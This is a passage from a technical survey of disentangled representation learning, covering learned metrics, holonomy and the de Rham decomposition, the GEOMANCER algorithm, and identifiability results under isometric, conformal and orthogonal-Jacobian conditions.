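| Encoder pullback | A differentiable encoder | Changes that the encoder ignores have length zero, and rescaling the representation changes the metric |
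| Neighbourhood graph | Dense samples and a distance that is reliable over short steps | Noise creates shortcuts, and sparse sampling leaves gaps |
| Task | A trained model for the task and a metric on its outputs | Factors that don't affect the output have length zero |

Many pretrained models have an encoder but no decoder. Cunningham therefore uses JᵀJ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, to measure a change in an observation by how far it moves the representation. If an encoder turns 4,096 pixels into ten numbers, changes in at least 4,086 independent directions have length zero, so JᵀJ isn't a true metric on the pixels. Cunningham blends it with the Euclidean metric, using (1 − λ)I + λJᵀJ with λ between 0 and 1, and describes this as a simple heuristic. The blend also brings back some of the faults of pixel distance.

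A more serious problem for factoring is that the encoder pullback assumes that straight-line distances between nearby points in the representation are correct. Dividing one coordinate by 3 changes the metric, so Syrota and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

The encoder pullback also predicts only the effects of small changes. In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) perturbed images in random directions and compared the change in the representation with the prediction from JᵀJ. In every trained encoder, the prediction was accurate for the smallest perturbations but too small for larger ones, and the discrepancy peaked before shrinking again as the perturbations grew. Encoders with random weights and a network that had memorised random labels showed no such peak. Szymkowiak and colleagues conclude that the peak reflects learning about real structure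 in the data. Random perturbations may produce images outside the set of natural images, so the error along actual factors could be different. Still, adding up many short steps, as Zaher and colleagues did for the distances above, is safer than extrapolating from one point.

A neighbourhood graph gives a way to estimate distances without a neural network. Each observation is connected to its nearest neighbours, or to everything within a chosen radius, and the distance between two observations is the length of the shortest path through the graph. *Rehabilitating Isomap* (Trosset and Büyükbaş, 2020) re-examines the proof that these distances converge to those on the manifold as sampling becomes denser, and concludes that convergence doesn't require a convex region, contrary to a common belief. Building the graph still requires a distance between neighbouring observations, so one still has to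 choose whether to compare their pixels or their features.

Noise can make the graph connect points that are far apart along the manifold, such as points on neighbouring layers of a rolled-up sheet, and a single shortcut can shorten many paths. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, look for connections whose two ends have neighbours that are far from each other in the graph. Because some good connections also fit this description, they temporarily remove all of these connections and permanently delete one only if the remaining path between its ends is long. Their guarantees apply as the noise shrinks to zero.

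A task can also supply the metric. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) describes pulling back the Euclidean metric from a classifier's logits, the raw scores it gives to each class. For a language model, the outputs could be next-token probabilities. However, the task may ignore a factor. If a classifier has a single cat-versus-dog score, J has one row, so JᵀJ gives a non-zero length to at most one independent direction at each point. A change in lighting might have zero length, and no later step could recover lighting from this metric.

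A researcher can also design the metric by hand. *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces* (2020) redirected the shortest paths in one VAE by increasing distances near selected images. This helps control a path, but the resulting geometry partly reflects the designer's preferences.

### From a metric to factors

Identifying a metric does not by itself factor the representation. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that their approach provides no canonical coordinates, which makes it harder to split the latent space into factors. They suggest looking for geometric factors instead, such as principal geodesics, the curved counterparts of principal components.

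An algorithm that looks for a product metric may find the wrong split, or none, if the metric doesn't suit the intended factors. Pixel distance, for example, doesn't suit the dot's position and brightness. Even a suitable metric may allow several splits. If position and hue together form a flat plane, rotating the axes doesn't change the form of the squared length dx² + dy², so the metric can't rule out mixtures of the two. Independence can't rule them out either when the factors are Gaussian.

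## Splitting a manifold whose metric is known

Suppose we have a product metric for pose and lighting, but we don't know which directions belong to pose, and the coordinates may mix the two factors. The metric can still be enough to find the split if we use holonomy, the rotation of an arrow carried around a closed loop.

### Carrying a vector around an octant

To carry an arrow across a plane without turning it, we keep its components fixed. On a curved surface, an arrow with fixed components would soon stick out of the surface, so we move it in small steps and project it onto the new tangent plane after each one. Parallel transport is the limit of this process as the steps become infinitely small. It preserves lengths and angles, and an arrow carried along a geodesic keeps a constant angle to the direction of travel. The result generally depends on the path, and we can measure this dependence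 by carrying arrows around closed loops (Clarke and Santoro, 2012, *Holonomy groups in riemannian geometry*).

The triangle on the globe with three right angles shows how the rotation builds up. On the unit sphere, it runs along the equator from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then north to the pole at (0, 0, 1), and then straight back to the start. It encloses one octant, an eighth of the sphere. Two arrows carried along it change as follows:

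| Position | Arrow that starts pointing north | Arrow that starts pointing east |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the start | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0), on the equator | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1), the pole | (0, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0), the start again | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The north arrow comes back pointing west, and the east arrow comes back pointing north. In east and north coordinates, the loop's holonomy matrix is R(90°), with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

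On the unit sphere, the angle of rotation in radians equals the enclosed area. An octant has one eighth of the sphere's area of 4π, so a loop around it rotates vectors by π/2, or 90°. The matrices for all the loops from one point form a group, called the holonomy group. Staying in place gives the identity, reversing a loop gives the inverse matrix, and following one loop with another multiplies their matrices. For the sphere, the group contains every rotation of the tangent plane.

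A 90° rotation of the tangent plane doesn't map any line through the origin to itself, so no direction on the sphere can be a factor on its own. Latitude and longitude aren't factors, even though they are orthogonal coordinates, because the octant loop turns a step north into a step west.

### Two planes that stay separate

On a product of two spheres, such as the positions of two lamps, the tangent space at each point has four dimensions, two for each sphere. A loop in the product consists of one loop on each sphere. If these enclose areas α and β, the holonomy matrix is

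H = diag(R(α), R(β))

Each block is a 2×2 rotation, and we can choose the two angles independently. Both tangent planes are invariant, meaning every holonomy matrix maps each to itself.

No other planes are invariant. Suppose U is an invariant subspace that contains the vector (a, b), where a belongs to the first plane and b to the second. A loop that encloses a quarter of the first sphere and stays at one point on the second rotates a by 180° and leaves b unchanged, so U also contains (−a, b). Half the sum of the two vectors is (0, b) and half their difference is (a, 0), so U contains both. If a isn't zero, U also contains the vector obtained when the octant loop rotates a by 90°, and therefore contains the whole first plane. The same argument applies to b. The only invariant subspaces are therefore the zero vector, the two planes and the whole tangent space.

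Someone who had only the holonomy matrices could recover the planes, even if the matrices were written in a basis that mixed the two lamps, because the argument doesn't use coordinates on the spheres.

### The de Rham theorem

Every product metric gives invariant subspaces. Georges de Rham proved the converse in 1952, under two conditions. The manifold must be simply connected, which means that every closed loop can shrink to a point, and complete, which means that every geodesic can continue indefinitely. In the form that Pfau and colleagues use, the theorem is:

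*Suppose a simply connected, complete Riemannian manifold M has a point x where the holonomy group leaves a subspace U invariant, and U is neither zero nor the whole tangent space. Then M is a product M₁ × M₂ with a product metric. At x, the tangent space of M₁ is U and that of M₂ is the orthogonal complement of U.*

Parallel transport of U and its complement along any path gives the tangent spaces of the factors at other points. If M₁ or M₂ has a smaller invariant subspace, we can split it by applying the theorem again. We stop when each remaining factor is either flat or irreducible (with no smaller invariant subspace).

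Without the two conditions, the theorem still holds locally: every point has a neighbourhood that is a product. Clarke and Santoro prove this by carrying U to nearby points. Different paths give the same result because a loop doesn't change U. The complement is also invariant, since holonomy matrices preserve angles. The two families of subspaces then provide coordinates, some for moving along U and the rest for moving along its complement. The metric has no cross-terms because the subspaces are orthogonal. The length of a step in one factor must also not depend on the position in the other, a condition that latitude and longitude on a sphere fail. Clarke and Santoro verify this condition by showing that the derivatives of the metric's entries for the first factor vanish in the directions of the second.

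The global theorem also assumes that the manifold is simply connected and complete, because its proof must assign each distant point a position in both factors. Clarke and Santoro follow a path to the point and keep only the part of each step that lies in one factor. On a simply connected manifold, every path to the point gives the same position. Completeness ensures that the projected path stays on the manifold.

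Missing combinations of factors can break completeness. Suppose objects on the left of an image can have any hue, but those on the right are always reddish. The data then fill an L-shaped region in a plot of position against hue. Each small patch of the interior is a rectangle, but the whole region isn't, because some horizontal lines end halfway across.

Loops that can't be shrunk to a point cause a different problem. One example has a sphere at each point of the interval from 0 to 1, with the last sphere joined to the first after a 90° turn about the vertical axis. Near each point, this space is a sphere times a line. But someone who travels straight along the interval from a point on the equator comes back to a different point on it and needs four circuits to return to the start, so the space as a whole is not a sphere times a circle.

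### Which splits are unique

The local and global versions of the theorem both come with a uniqueness result. *Similarity structures and de Rham decomposition* (2015) states that if a manifold splits into a flat part and non-flat irreducible factors, this decomposition is unique up to the order of the factors. Foertsch and Lytchak, in *The de Rham decomposition theorem for metric spaces*, point out that the theorem determines both the shapes of the factors and the set of points we can reach from a given point by varying only one factor. For example, a product of two identical spheres splits into those spheres in only one way, apart from their order.

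Holonomy can separate the flat part from the other factors but can't split it further, because holonomy matrices leave every flat direction fixed. For the product of a sphere and a straight line, the matrix is diag(R(α), 1). The vectors fixed by every loop form a single line, which we can pick out as a factor. With a second straight line, the matrix becomes diag(R(α), 1, 1), which fixes every vector in the plane of the last two coordinates. This flat plane separates from the sphere, but any two orthogonal axes within it give a valid product. *The uniqueness in the de Rham-Wu decomposition* (Chen, 2011) therefore keeps all the flat directions together in one block.

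Every one-dimensional factor is flat, because a vector on a curve has no second direction to turn towards. Horizontal position, vertical position, hue, size and brightness are all one-dimensional, and they are among the most common factors in disentanglement datasets. Holonomy can separate at most one such factor. If a dataset has several, holonomy can only group them into one flat block.

A torus shows the problem well. Let x and y be an object's horizontal and vertical positions on a continuous grid that wraps around, both measured as angles, and map them to

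f(x, y) = (cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y)

The torus with coordinates x and y is the continuous version of the code that satisfied the linear definition of disentanglement. It is flat, because the squared length of a small step is dx² + dy². Every loop, including one that goes all the way around the torus, has the identity as its holonomy matrix, so every direction is invariant. A holonomy method therefore cannot distinguish the x and y directions from the diagonals, even though the representation is perfectly disentangled in the symmetry-based sense.

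Distances over the whole torus contain more information than holonomy does. De Rham's global theorem requires every loop to shrink to a point, which a loop around the torus can't do, but Foertsch and Lytchak prove a uniqueness theorem without this requirement. Under their theorem, only copies of the infinite straight line can be exchanged for one another, so the two circles are determined. The diagonals, for example, can't be the axes of a product, because such axes cross only once, and the paths from (0°, 0°) in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) cross again at (180°, 180°). The diagonal moves did form a product on the finite grids with an odd number of columns, because no position on those grids lies exactly halfway around.

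### From loops to matrices that do not change

The holonomy group involves every loop through a point, so we can't compute it directly from data. But we can look for something that no loop changes. Let Πᵢ be the matrix that projects a tangent vector onto the i-th factor. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for that factor's tangent space, then Πᵢ = UUᵀ. A loop replaces U with UQ for some orthogonal matrix Q, and

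(UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ

So transport around the loop can rotate the basis without changing the projection. Likewise, transport between two points can rotate the basis, but it takes the projection at one point to the projection at the other.

Galaev (2016), in *On the de Rham-Wu decomposition for Riemannian and Lorentzian manifolds*, uses this idea to split a metric given by a formula. His method looks for all the symmetric bilinear forms (symmetric matrices in an orthonormal basis) that transport leaves unchanged. If there is no flat part, the number of linearly independent forms equals the number of factors. Given these forms, finding the factors takes only linear algebra at a single point.

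He illustrates the method with two unit spheres. With y₁ and y₃ as the angles from the poles, and y₂ and y₄ as the longitudes, the squared length of a step is

dy₁² + sin²y₁ dy₂² + dy₃² + sin²y₃ dy₄²

Galaev hides the split by using x₁ = y₁ − y₃, x₂ = y₂ − y₄, x₃ = y₃ and x₄ = y₄ instead. The metric now has cross-terms, and it is no longer obvious that it splits. A computer algebra system finds a two-parameter family of unchanging forms, so there are two factors. One member of the family is

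dx₃² + sin²x₃ dx₄²

Steps in x₁ or x₂ alone have length zero under this form, so these two directions span the tangent plane of one sphere. Their orthogonal complement is the tangent plane of the other sphere. Galaev uses these planes to recover coordinates in which the cross-terms vanish.

### How GEOMANCER works

Data rarely come with a formula for the metric. Pfau and colleagues therefore developed GEOMANCER, the Geometric Manifold Component Estimator, which looks for unchanging matrices on a finite set of points. Each point is a list of n numbers, and straight-line distances between nearby points must match the metric. The user also supplies k, the dimension of the manifold.

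GEOMANCER builds a neighbour graph by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours. In their experiments, Pfau and colleagues used 2k neighbours for a k-dimensional manifold, which is ten for the five-dimensional bunny manifold.

The algorithm estimates the tangent space at each point xᵢ by applying principal component analysis to the differences xⱼ − xᵢ between the point and its neighbours xⱼ. The k directions of greatest variation form the columns of an n × k matrix Uᵢ and give an orthonormal basis for the estimated tangent space.

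For each pair of neighbours, the k × k matrix UⱼᵀUᵢ projects vectors from the first tangent space onto the second. Projection shrinks some vectors, so GEOMANCER uses the nearest orthogonal matrix, Qᵢⱼ, as the transport matrix. For example, two points on the equator of the unit sphere might be 10° apart. With east and north as the basis at both points, the projection is diag(cos 10°, 1), which shortens eastward vectors by about 1.5%. The nearest orthogonal matrix is the identity, which is the exact parallel transport along the equator.

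**Connection Laplacian.** Suppose we assign a k × k matrix Σᵢ to every point. The second-order connection Laplacian Δ² compares each matrix with those of its neighbours after transport:

Δ²[Σ]ᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ − QᵢⱼᵀΣⱼQᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over the neighbours j of i. If transport takes the matrix at each point to the matrices at its neighbours, every term is zero. Pfau and colleagues describe the same operator using a random walk in which each walker carries a tangent vector. The Laplacian then gives the rate at which the average of vvᵀ changes at each point. Their Theorem 2 states that on a product manifold, Δ² maps the projection onto each factor to zero.

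**Near-zero eigenvectors.** Stacking the matrices at all the points into one long vector turns Δ² into a large sparse matrix. The projections are eigenvectors of this matrix with eigenvalue zero, or close to zero for sampled data. GEOMANCER computes the smallest eigenvalues and looks for a gap between the near-zero ones and the rest.

Some other matrices also have small eigenvalues. On an ordinary sphere, the matrix that rotates tangent vectors by 90° doesn't change under transport, because rotations of a plane commute. It is skew-symmetric, so GEOMANCER removes it by allowing only symmetric matrices. Multiples of the identity that vary slowly from point to point can have small eigenvalues, and GEOMANCER removes them by requiring the diagonal entries to sum to zero. This also removes the identity itself, so m factors now give m − 1 eigenvectors with near-zero eigenvalues. For pose and lighting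 there is one, proportional to diag(2, 2, 2, −3, −3) in a suitable basis.

Pfau and colleagues also found four skew-symmetric eigenvectors with small eigenvalues for each three-dimensional sphere, and left their interpretation open. These eigenvalues can't be exactly zero, because a skew-symmetric 3×3 matrix has an axis, and the holonomy group of the three-dimensional sphere contains rotations that move any axis. The eigenvalues may simply be small and positive.

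**Joint diagonalisation.** With more than two factors, the eigenvectors are usually linear combinations of projections. At each point, GEOMANCER searches for a single orthonormal basis in which all the matrices are diagonal. Such a basis exists because projections onto orthogonal subspaces share their eigenvectors.

**Clustering.** Each basis vector now has a list of diagonal entries, one from each eigenvector. Vectors from the same factor have the same list. For three ordinary spheres, the two matrices at a point could be proportional to

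diag(1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and diag(1, 1, 1, 1, −2, −2)

When both matrices are scaled to the same size, the six basis vectors have only three different pairs of entries: (0.50, 0.29), (−0.50, 0.29) and (0, −0.58). These are the corners of an equilateral triangle. GEOMANCER groups vectors whose pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.5, and each group spans the tangent space of one factor.

GEOMANCER outputs a set of subspaces at every data point. This gives the number of factors and their dimensions but no coordinates for them, so two images with the same pose and different lighting don't automatically receive the same pose code. GEOMANCER also doesn't compute subspaces for new points, although Pfau and colleagues mention extensions of spectral methods that could.

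### What flat factors do to the algorithm

With two or more flat dimensions, the number of near-zero eigenvectors no longer matches the number of factors. On a flat torus, *every* constant symmetric matrix is unchanged by transport. Suppose a manifold has c curved irreducible factors, and transport leaves every vector in its f flat dimensions unchanged. After removing the identity, the number of zero eigenvectors is c + f(f + 1)/2 − 1, which gives:

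| Manifold | True factors | Zero eigenvectors | Factors implied by the m − 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spheres | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A sphere and a circle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A flat torus | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A sphere and a flat torus | 3 | 3 | 4 |

For the torus, the rule implies three factors in a two-dimensional space, which is impossible. Joint diagonalisation also fails. The two eigenvectors can be the matrices diag(1, −1), whose own eigenvectors lie along the axes, and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose own eigenvectors lie along the diagonals, so no basis makes both matrices diagonal. A poor joint diagonalisation or an implausible number of factors is a reason to suspect a flat block.

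Pfau and colleagues require every factor to have non-trivial holonomy. The second row shows that this is slightly stricter than necessary, because a single flat dimension causes no problems.

Galaev avoids the problem by first finding the tangent vector fields that transport leaves unchanged. These span the flat part, which he sets aside before splitting the rest. The same step should be possible on data, using a version of the Laplacian that compares vectors instead of matrices. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026) proves a related result for graphs with a two-dimensional vector at each node and a rotation on each edge. The consistent assignments of vectors form a two-dimensional space if every loop gives the identity, but only the zero assignment is consistent if any loop gives another rotation. Dividing the flat part itself requires other information, such as statistical independence.

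### Experiments with known and unknown metrics

Pfau and colleagues first tested GEOMANCER on products of spheres and rotation groups in various dimensions. They sampled each factor uniformly, wrote its points as unit vectors or rotation matrices, and concatenated the entries into one vector. The straight-line metric is then exactly a product metric, so the theory applies.

The largest product had five ordinary spheres, for ten dimensions in total. In every case, the eigenvalues had a gap at the correct number of factors, and the gap grew with more data. Once a dataset was large enough, the fraction of points with the correct number and dimensions of subspaces rose sharply, and the angles between the recovered and true subspaces began to shrink. More complex manifolds needed more data. GEOMANCER also worked on rotation groups, which aren't simply connected, because it only needs the local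 split.

The second test used the images of the Stanford Bunny and a similar set for the Stanford Dragon. The true state of each image was a list of twelve numbers, nine for the rotation matrix of the pose and three for the direction of the lamp. Pfau and colleagues ran GEOMANCER on these lists, on altered versions of them and on representations computed from the images. At each point, they matched the recovered subspaces to the true ones in the best order and averaged the largest angle between each pair. A subspace of the wrong dimension counted as a right angle, or 1.57 radians. The mean errors in radians were:

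| Input to GEOMANCER | Bunny | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| True state, randomly rotated | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| True state, each number rescaled | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| True state after a random linear map | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps, 15 dimensions | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| β-VAE representation | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Chance | 1.26 | 1.26 |

On the true state of the bunny, the error was about 1.4°. Rotating the twelve-dimensional space mixed the pose and lighting numbers but made no difference to the error, because rotation preserves all distances. After a random linear map, which mixes the numbers without preserving distances, the error was no better than chance. Such a map generally introduces cross-terms between pose and lighting, so the metric is no longer a product.

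The result for rescaling is harder to explain. Multiplying each number by its own constant turns the lamp's sphere into an ellipsoid and distorts the set of poses, but it doesn't create cross-terms between pose and lighting. The result still has a product metric with two curved factors, which GEOMANCER should be able to separate with enough data. Pfau and colleagues treat the poor result as further evidence that GEOMANCER needs an accurate metric. The likely problem, however, is that stretching makes the sampling uneven, so that with 100,000 points, ten neighbours no longer give good estimates of the tangent spaces. The error also varied greatly between random scalings, with a standard deviation of 0.68 for the bunny.

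Laplacian eigenmaps place points in a new space using only a graph of which points are neighbours. Here the graph came from the true states, so this test also used information that pixels don't provide. The error of 0.37 radians (about 21°) is far from exact but much better than chance. This suggests a learned metric doesn't have to be perfect if it gets the neighbours right.

GEOMANCER did no better than chance on the bunny when it worked from images, whether it received the pixels or the β-VAE's vectors. Pixel distance isn't a product metric for pose and lighting, and β-VAE training isn't designed to produce one. Pfau and colleagues concluded in 2020 that disentangling full 3D rotations from pixels without further information was an open problem. Their algorithm reduced it to finding the right metric.

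### The cost of higher dimensions

A symmetric k × k matrix whose diagonal sums to zero has k(k + 1)/2 − 1 free entries, which is 14 for five dimensions, 54 for ten and 209 for twenty. Each connection between neighbours adds a square block with that many rows to Δ², so each block has 196 entries in five dimensions, 2,916 in ten and 43,681 in twenty. Pfau and colleagues describe this growth as proportional to the fourth power of k. If the number of neighbours also grows in proportion to k, as it did in their experiments, the total grows with the fifth power.

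The dimension that matters is that of the manifold, not the number of pixels or coordinates, but the method still soon requires a lot of computation. On ordinary processors, two spheres with 10,000 points took minutes, while the most complex manifolds took days. Pfau and colleagues stopped the largest runs, including five spheres with a million points, after five days. For the rendered objects, they spread some steps over 100 to 1,000 processors, which let them finish most steps in minutes. They suggest that new approximations or a trained network could replace the large matrix.

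### Later methods and the missing metric

*Product Manifold Learning* (2020) uses the ordinary graph Laplacian, which compares numbers at neighbouring points instead of matrices. This method can use a manifold's overall shape as well as its curvature. On a product manifold, multiplying an eigenfunction of one factor by an eigenfunction of the other gives an eigenfunction of the whole, and its eigenvalue is the sum of theirs, as *Spectral Self-supervised Feature Selection* (2024) also explains. On a rectangle with sides 1 and 0.8, for example, the slowest variation along the long side has eigenvalue 9.87, the slowest along the short side has 15.42, and their product has 25.29. *Product Manifold Learning* looks for eigenvectors that are approximately products of two others, and takes this as a hint that those two belong to different factors.

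This can separate the sides of a rectangle even though a rectangle is flat. But if the sides are equal, the first two eigenvalues are also equal, and a numerical routine may return any mixture of the two eigenvectors. The approach still needs the product metric.

Other researchers have avoided learning the metric. *Learning disentangled representations via product manifold projection* (2021) learns from pairs of samples instead, on the grounds that the factors' metrics are unlikely to be known in practice. *Disentangled Representation Learning with the Gromov-Monge Gap* (2024) trains a model to keep the distortion of certain geometric features small and reports better results on four benchmarks, but someone still has to choose those features in advance.

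Researchers have also begun to measure holonomy in trained networks. These measurements can show that the result of a change depends on the path, but they don't split the representation into factors. *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) moved a handwritten digit around a small four-step loop and tracked how the features rotated. The holonomy was about a thousand times smaller in a network designed to respond consistently to shifts than in one without this property. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) reports holonomy in a language model, using transport maps fitted to its activations.

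None of these methods learns, from pixels alone, a metric in which full 3D pose and lighting form a product, and the problem still appears to be open in 2026. The identifiability theorem of Syrota and colleagues doesn't solve it, because the metric it identifies still depends on the one chosen for the images. A learned metric is also hard to check on natural images. Koulakis and Seibold note in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that the geometry of real-world datasets can only be estimated coarsely, and that manifolds with exactly known geometry are of limited use as tests.

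## Adding statistical independence to the geometry

Holonomy cannot separate the flat factors of a manifold from one another, because a flat metric is the same along every set of perpendicular axes. If the factors are also statistically independent, their distribution may identify one set of axes. Independence alone is not enough, because infinitely many nonlinear mixtures of the factors are also independent. Distances can rule out these mixtures, so that independence is needed only to determine a rotation.

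### Settling the rotation

If the soft white dot on a black background keeps a constant brightness and stays away from the edges, a small shift of a given size changes the pixels by the same amount wherever the dot is and whichever way it moves. In suitable units, the map from position to image is then a local isometry, so it preserves the lengths of small steps and the angles between them. Its Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I.

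Suppose two models with locally isometric decoders produce the same images. Decoding a vector with one model and encoding the image with the other gives a map between two flat spaces that preserves local distances. On a connected region, such a map can only shift, rotate or reflect the region. This reduces the unknown nonlinear map to an unknown rotation, which linear ICA can try to estimate.

Whether it succeeds depends on the distribution. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and rotate them by 45°:

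t₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

The new coordinates are uncorrelated because s₁ and s₂ have equal variances, but rotating the square makes t₁ and t₂ dependent. Their squares have a correlation of −3/7, or about −0.43, whereas s₁² and s₂² are uncorrelated. Requiring independence therefore rules out the rotation.

If s₁ and s₂ are instead standard Gaussians, the rotated pair has the same distribution as the original, so the rotation still cannot be detected, as in linear ICA.

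An isometry also fixes the scale of each factor, which linear ICA doesn't. Suppose the Gaussians have variances 1 and 4. After a 45° rotation, both variances are 2.5 and the covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The resulting correlation of −0.6 makes the rotation detectable. Linear ICA can't use this correlation, because a model can rescale both factors to variance 1 before rotating them. Under an isometry, only Gaussian factors with equal variances stay ambiguous.

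Horan, Richardson and Weiss published an identifiability result for local isometries in 2021. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) cites it as one of several results that restrict the map, and proposes a much weaker restriction.

The shape of the region that the latent vectors fill can settle the rotation in place of independence. Pan, Niu and Zhang, in *Geometric Inductive Biases for Identifiable Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, assume that this region is a box with sides along the axes. Rotating the box by 45° makes it stick out of its original outline, whatever the density inside. They also train the decoder's Jacobian to have orthogonal columns, with the length of each column depending only on the corresponding coordinate. Such a decoder becomes an isometry once we rescale each coordinate separately.

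### Looser conditions on the map

Few factors change an image by the same amount everywhere. When the dot's brightness b varies along with its horizontal position x and vertical position y, the squared length of a small step is

b²(c²dx² + c²dy²) + k²db²

where c and k depend on the dot's shape. We can rescale each factor separately by setting X = cx, Y = cy and B = k log b, which turns this into

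b²(dX² + dY² + dB²)

As the dot gets brighter, steps in all three factors now get longer at the same rate. Such a map is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles but not lengths. Its Jacobian satisfies JᵀJ = λ²I, where λ can vary from point to point.

With three or more factors, Liouville's theorem limits conformal maps between regions of flat space to combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, scalings and inversions. An inversion sends x to x/‖x‖², which swaps the inside and outside of the unit sphere. Independence therefore has to exclude inversions as well as rotations, and Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf proved in 2022 that it does. In Cunningham's summary, their theorem requires at least three independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, and a mild regularity condition on each. The factors are then determined up to order, sign, shifts and a shared scale.

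Two factors aren't enough, as the following example shows. Let x and y be independent, each distributed like the positive half of a standard Gaussian. Their joint density on this quarter of the plane depends only on the distance r from the corner, so r and the angle θ are independent too. The map from (log r, θ) to (x, y) has the Jacobian columns

r(cos θ, sin θ) and r(−sin θ, cos θ)

These are perpendicular and equally long, so the map is conformal. The map that leaves x and y unchanged is also conformal. Two pairs of independent, non-Gaussian factors each fit the data perfectly.

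A weaker condition requires the columns of J to be orthogonal but lets their lengths differ, so JᵀJ is diagonal. Two dots that never overlap, each with its own position and brightness, satisfy this condition. The map isn't conformal, because brightening one dot makes the image change more when that dot moves, but not when the other does.

Even orthogonality excludes some ordinary factors that a person would consider separate, such as the brightness and size of a dot. Increasing either one raises the value of every pixel the dot covers. The two columns therefore overlap and have no negative entries, so their inner product is positive.

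| Condition on the map | Jacobian | Example | What independence still has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | JᵀJ = I | A dot that moves at constant brightness | A rotation or reflection |
| Conformal, at least three factors | JᵀJ = λ²I | A dot that moves and changes brightness | A rotation, reflection or inversion |
| Orthogonal columns | JᵀJ diagonal | Two separate dots that move and change brightness | A choice among infinitely many curved coordinate systems |

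### A claim to overcome the impossibility result

Simon and colleagues work with orthogonal columns. They regard orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor, because each factor should change the observation in its own direction. They state two results that identify the factors up to order and an invertible remapping of each one. Proposition 1 covers independent factors, of which at most one is Gaussian. Proposition 2 allows dependent factors but requires that all combinations of their values occur, so that the factors fill a box after each is rescaled separately. For instance, altitude and temperature are correlated, but high altitude can still occur with a warm temperature, as in a heated room on a mountain.

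They present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers unrestricted maps, so a result for restricted maps doesn't contradict it. But the restriction does remove their rotation counterexample in a simple case, where the observation is just position and hue plotted on a plane. In that case, the mixed factors have orthogonal columns only where the two Gaussian values are equal in size.

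Orthogonality alone doesn't remove every counterexample. Simon and colleagues point out that if a model takes the raw observed variables as the factors, its Jacobian is the identity, so the columns are always orthogonal. They also discuss the position of a ball on a field, which we can describe in Cartesian or polar coordinates. Both descriptions have orthogonal columns, and without a further assumption neither is the true one.

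Proposition 1 is meant to resolve such cases through independence, but the half-Gaussian example has two independent descriptions with orthogonal columns. A regularity condition excludes this example. When we replace each factor with its percentile, the map from percentiles to observations must remain smooth and non-degenerate all the way to 0 and 100. The polar description fails because every angle gives the same point at r = 0, and the Cartesian description fails because x grows without limit as its percentile approaches 100. The condition also excludes every linear map of unbounded factors, so the proposition doesn't cover linear ICA with Gaussian or logistic sources, although ICA can handle the logistic ones.

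Bounded factors avoid that difficulty but lead to another. Let a ball's position (x, y) fill the unit square, and define

u = x + 0.1 sin(πx) cos(πy)

The coordinate u runs from 0 on the left edge to 1 on the right edge, but halfway across the square it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as y goes from 0 to 1. From each height v on the left edge, a path crosses every line of constant u at a right angle. These paths fill the square, so each position has exactly one pair (u, v), and every pair with both values between 0 and 1 occurs. The Jacobian of the map from (u, v) to positions has orthogonal columns, and so does the Jacobian of the map from (x, y), so Proposition 2 would be false if it assumed only orthogonality and a full box of coordinate values.

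Another part of its first assumption rules out this example. At each point, a rotation R relates the unit directions of one model's columns to those of the other's. The assumption requires that if R doesn't change, to any order, when we vary each factor alone, then it also doesn't change when we vary several factors together. In the example, the two sets of directions agree along all four edges, so at a corner, varying u or v alone leaves R unchanged, but varying both changes it.

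Simon and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that a purely joint effect would belong to no single factor. But the condition compares two models and prevents them from belonging to the same class. A class could contain either the Cartesian model or the wavy one, and the observations don't determine which class to choose. They describe the assumption as a definition of the factors one wants, not as a property to check in a dataset. This is reasonable, but it means the user supplies much of the information that identifies the factors.

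They also sketch a short proof for conformal maps, but it has a gap. The proof rescales each coordinate until the map between two models preserves volume, and then relies on that map preserving angles, but rescaling coordinates separately generally changes angles.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows (invertible networks that model a density) on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Flows without a constraint on the Jacobian fitted the data but didn't recover the factors. Flows with a penalty for non-orthogonal Jacobian columns often recovered the factors almost perfectly, about equally well whether the factors were independent or dependent. The factors filled a box and the maps that generated the data had Jacobians with orthogonal columns, so the experiments show that training can work when the main assumptions hold.

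A second experiment helps explain why VAEs sometimes disentangle images. A standard VAE adds separate noise to each coordinate of its code, and earlier proofs link this to orthogonal columns in the decoder. Simon and colleagues replaced the separate noise in a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution but kept the preference for independent coordinates. One common disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered rooms, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on the simple shapes of dSprites. Orthogonality seems to matter, although the more flexible model may also have trained differently in other ways. The 3DShapes results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for the ordinary β-VAE.

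### Factors defined by what they change

Matthes and colleagues define factors by their effects on the observations, so their results hold for almost any density, including densities with correlated factors. They propose several criteria, each with its own identifiability theorem.

The strictest, Type D, requires that no observed number responds to two factors. If u is a small change in one factor and v a small change in another, the resulting changes in the image satisfy

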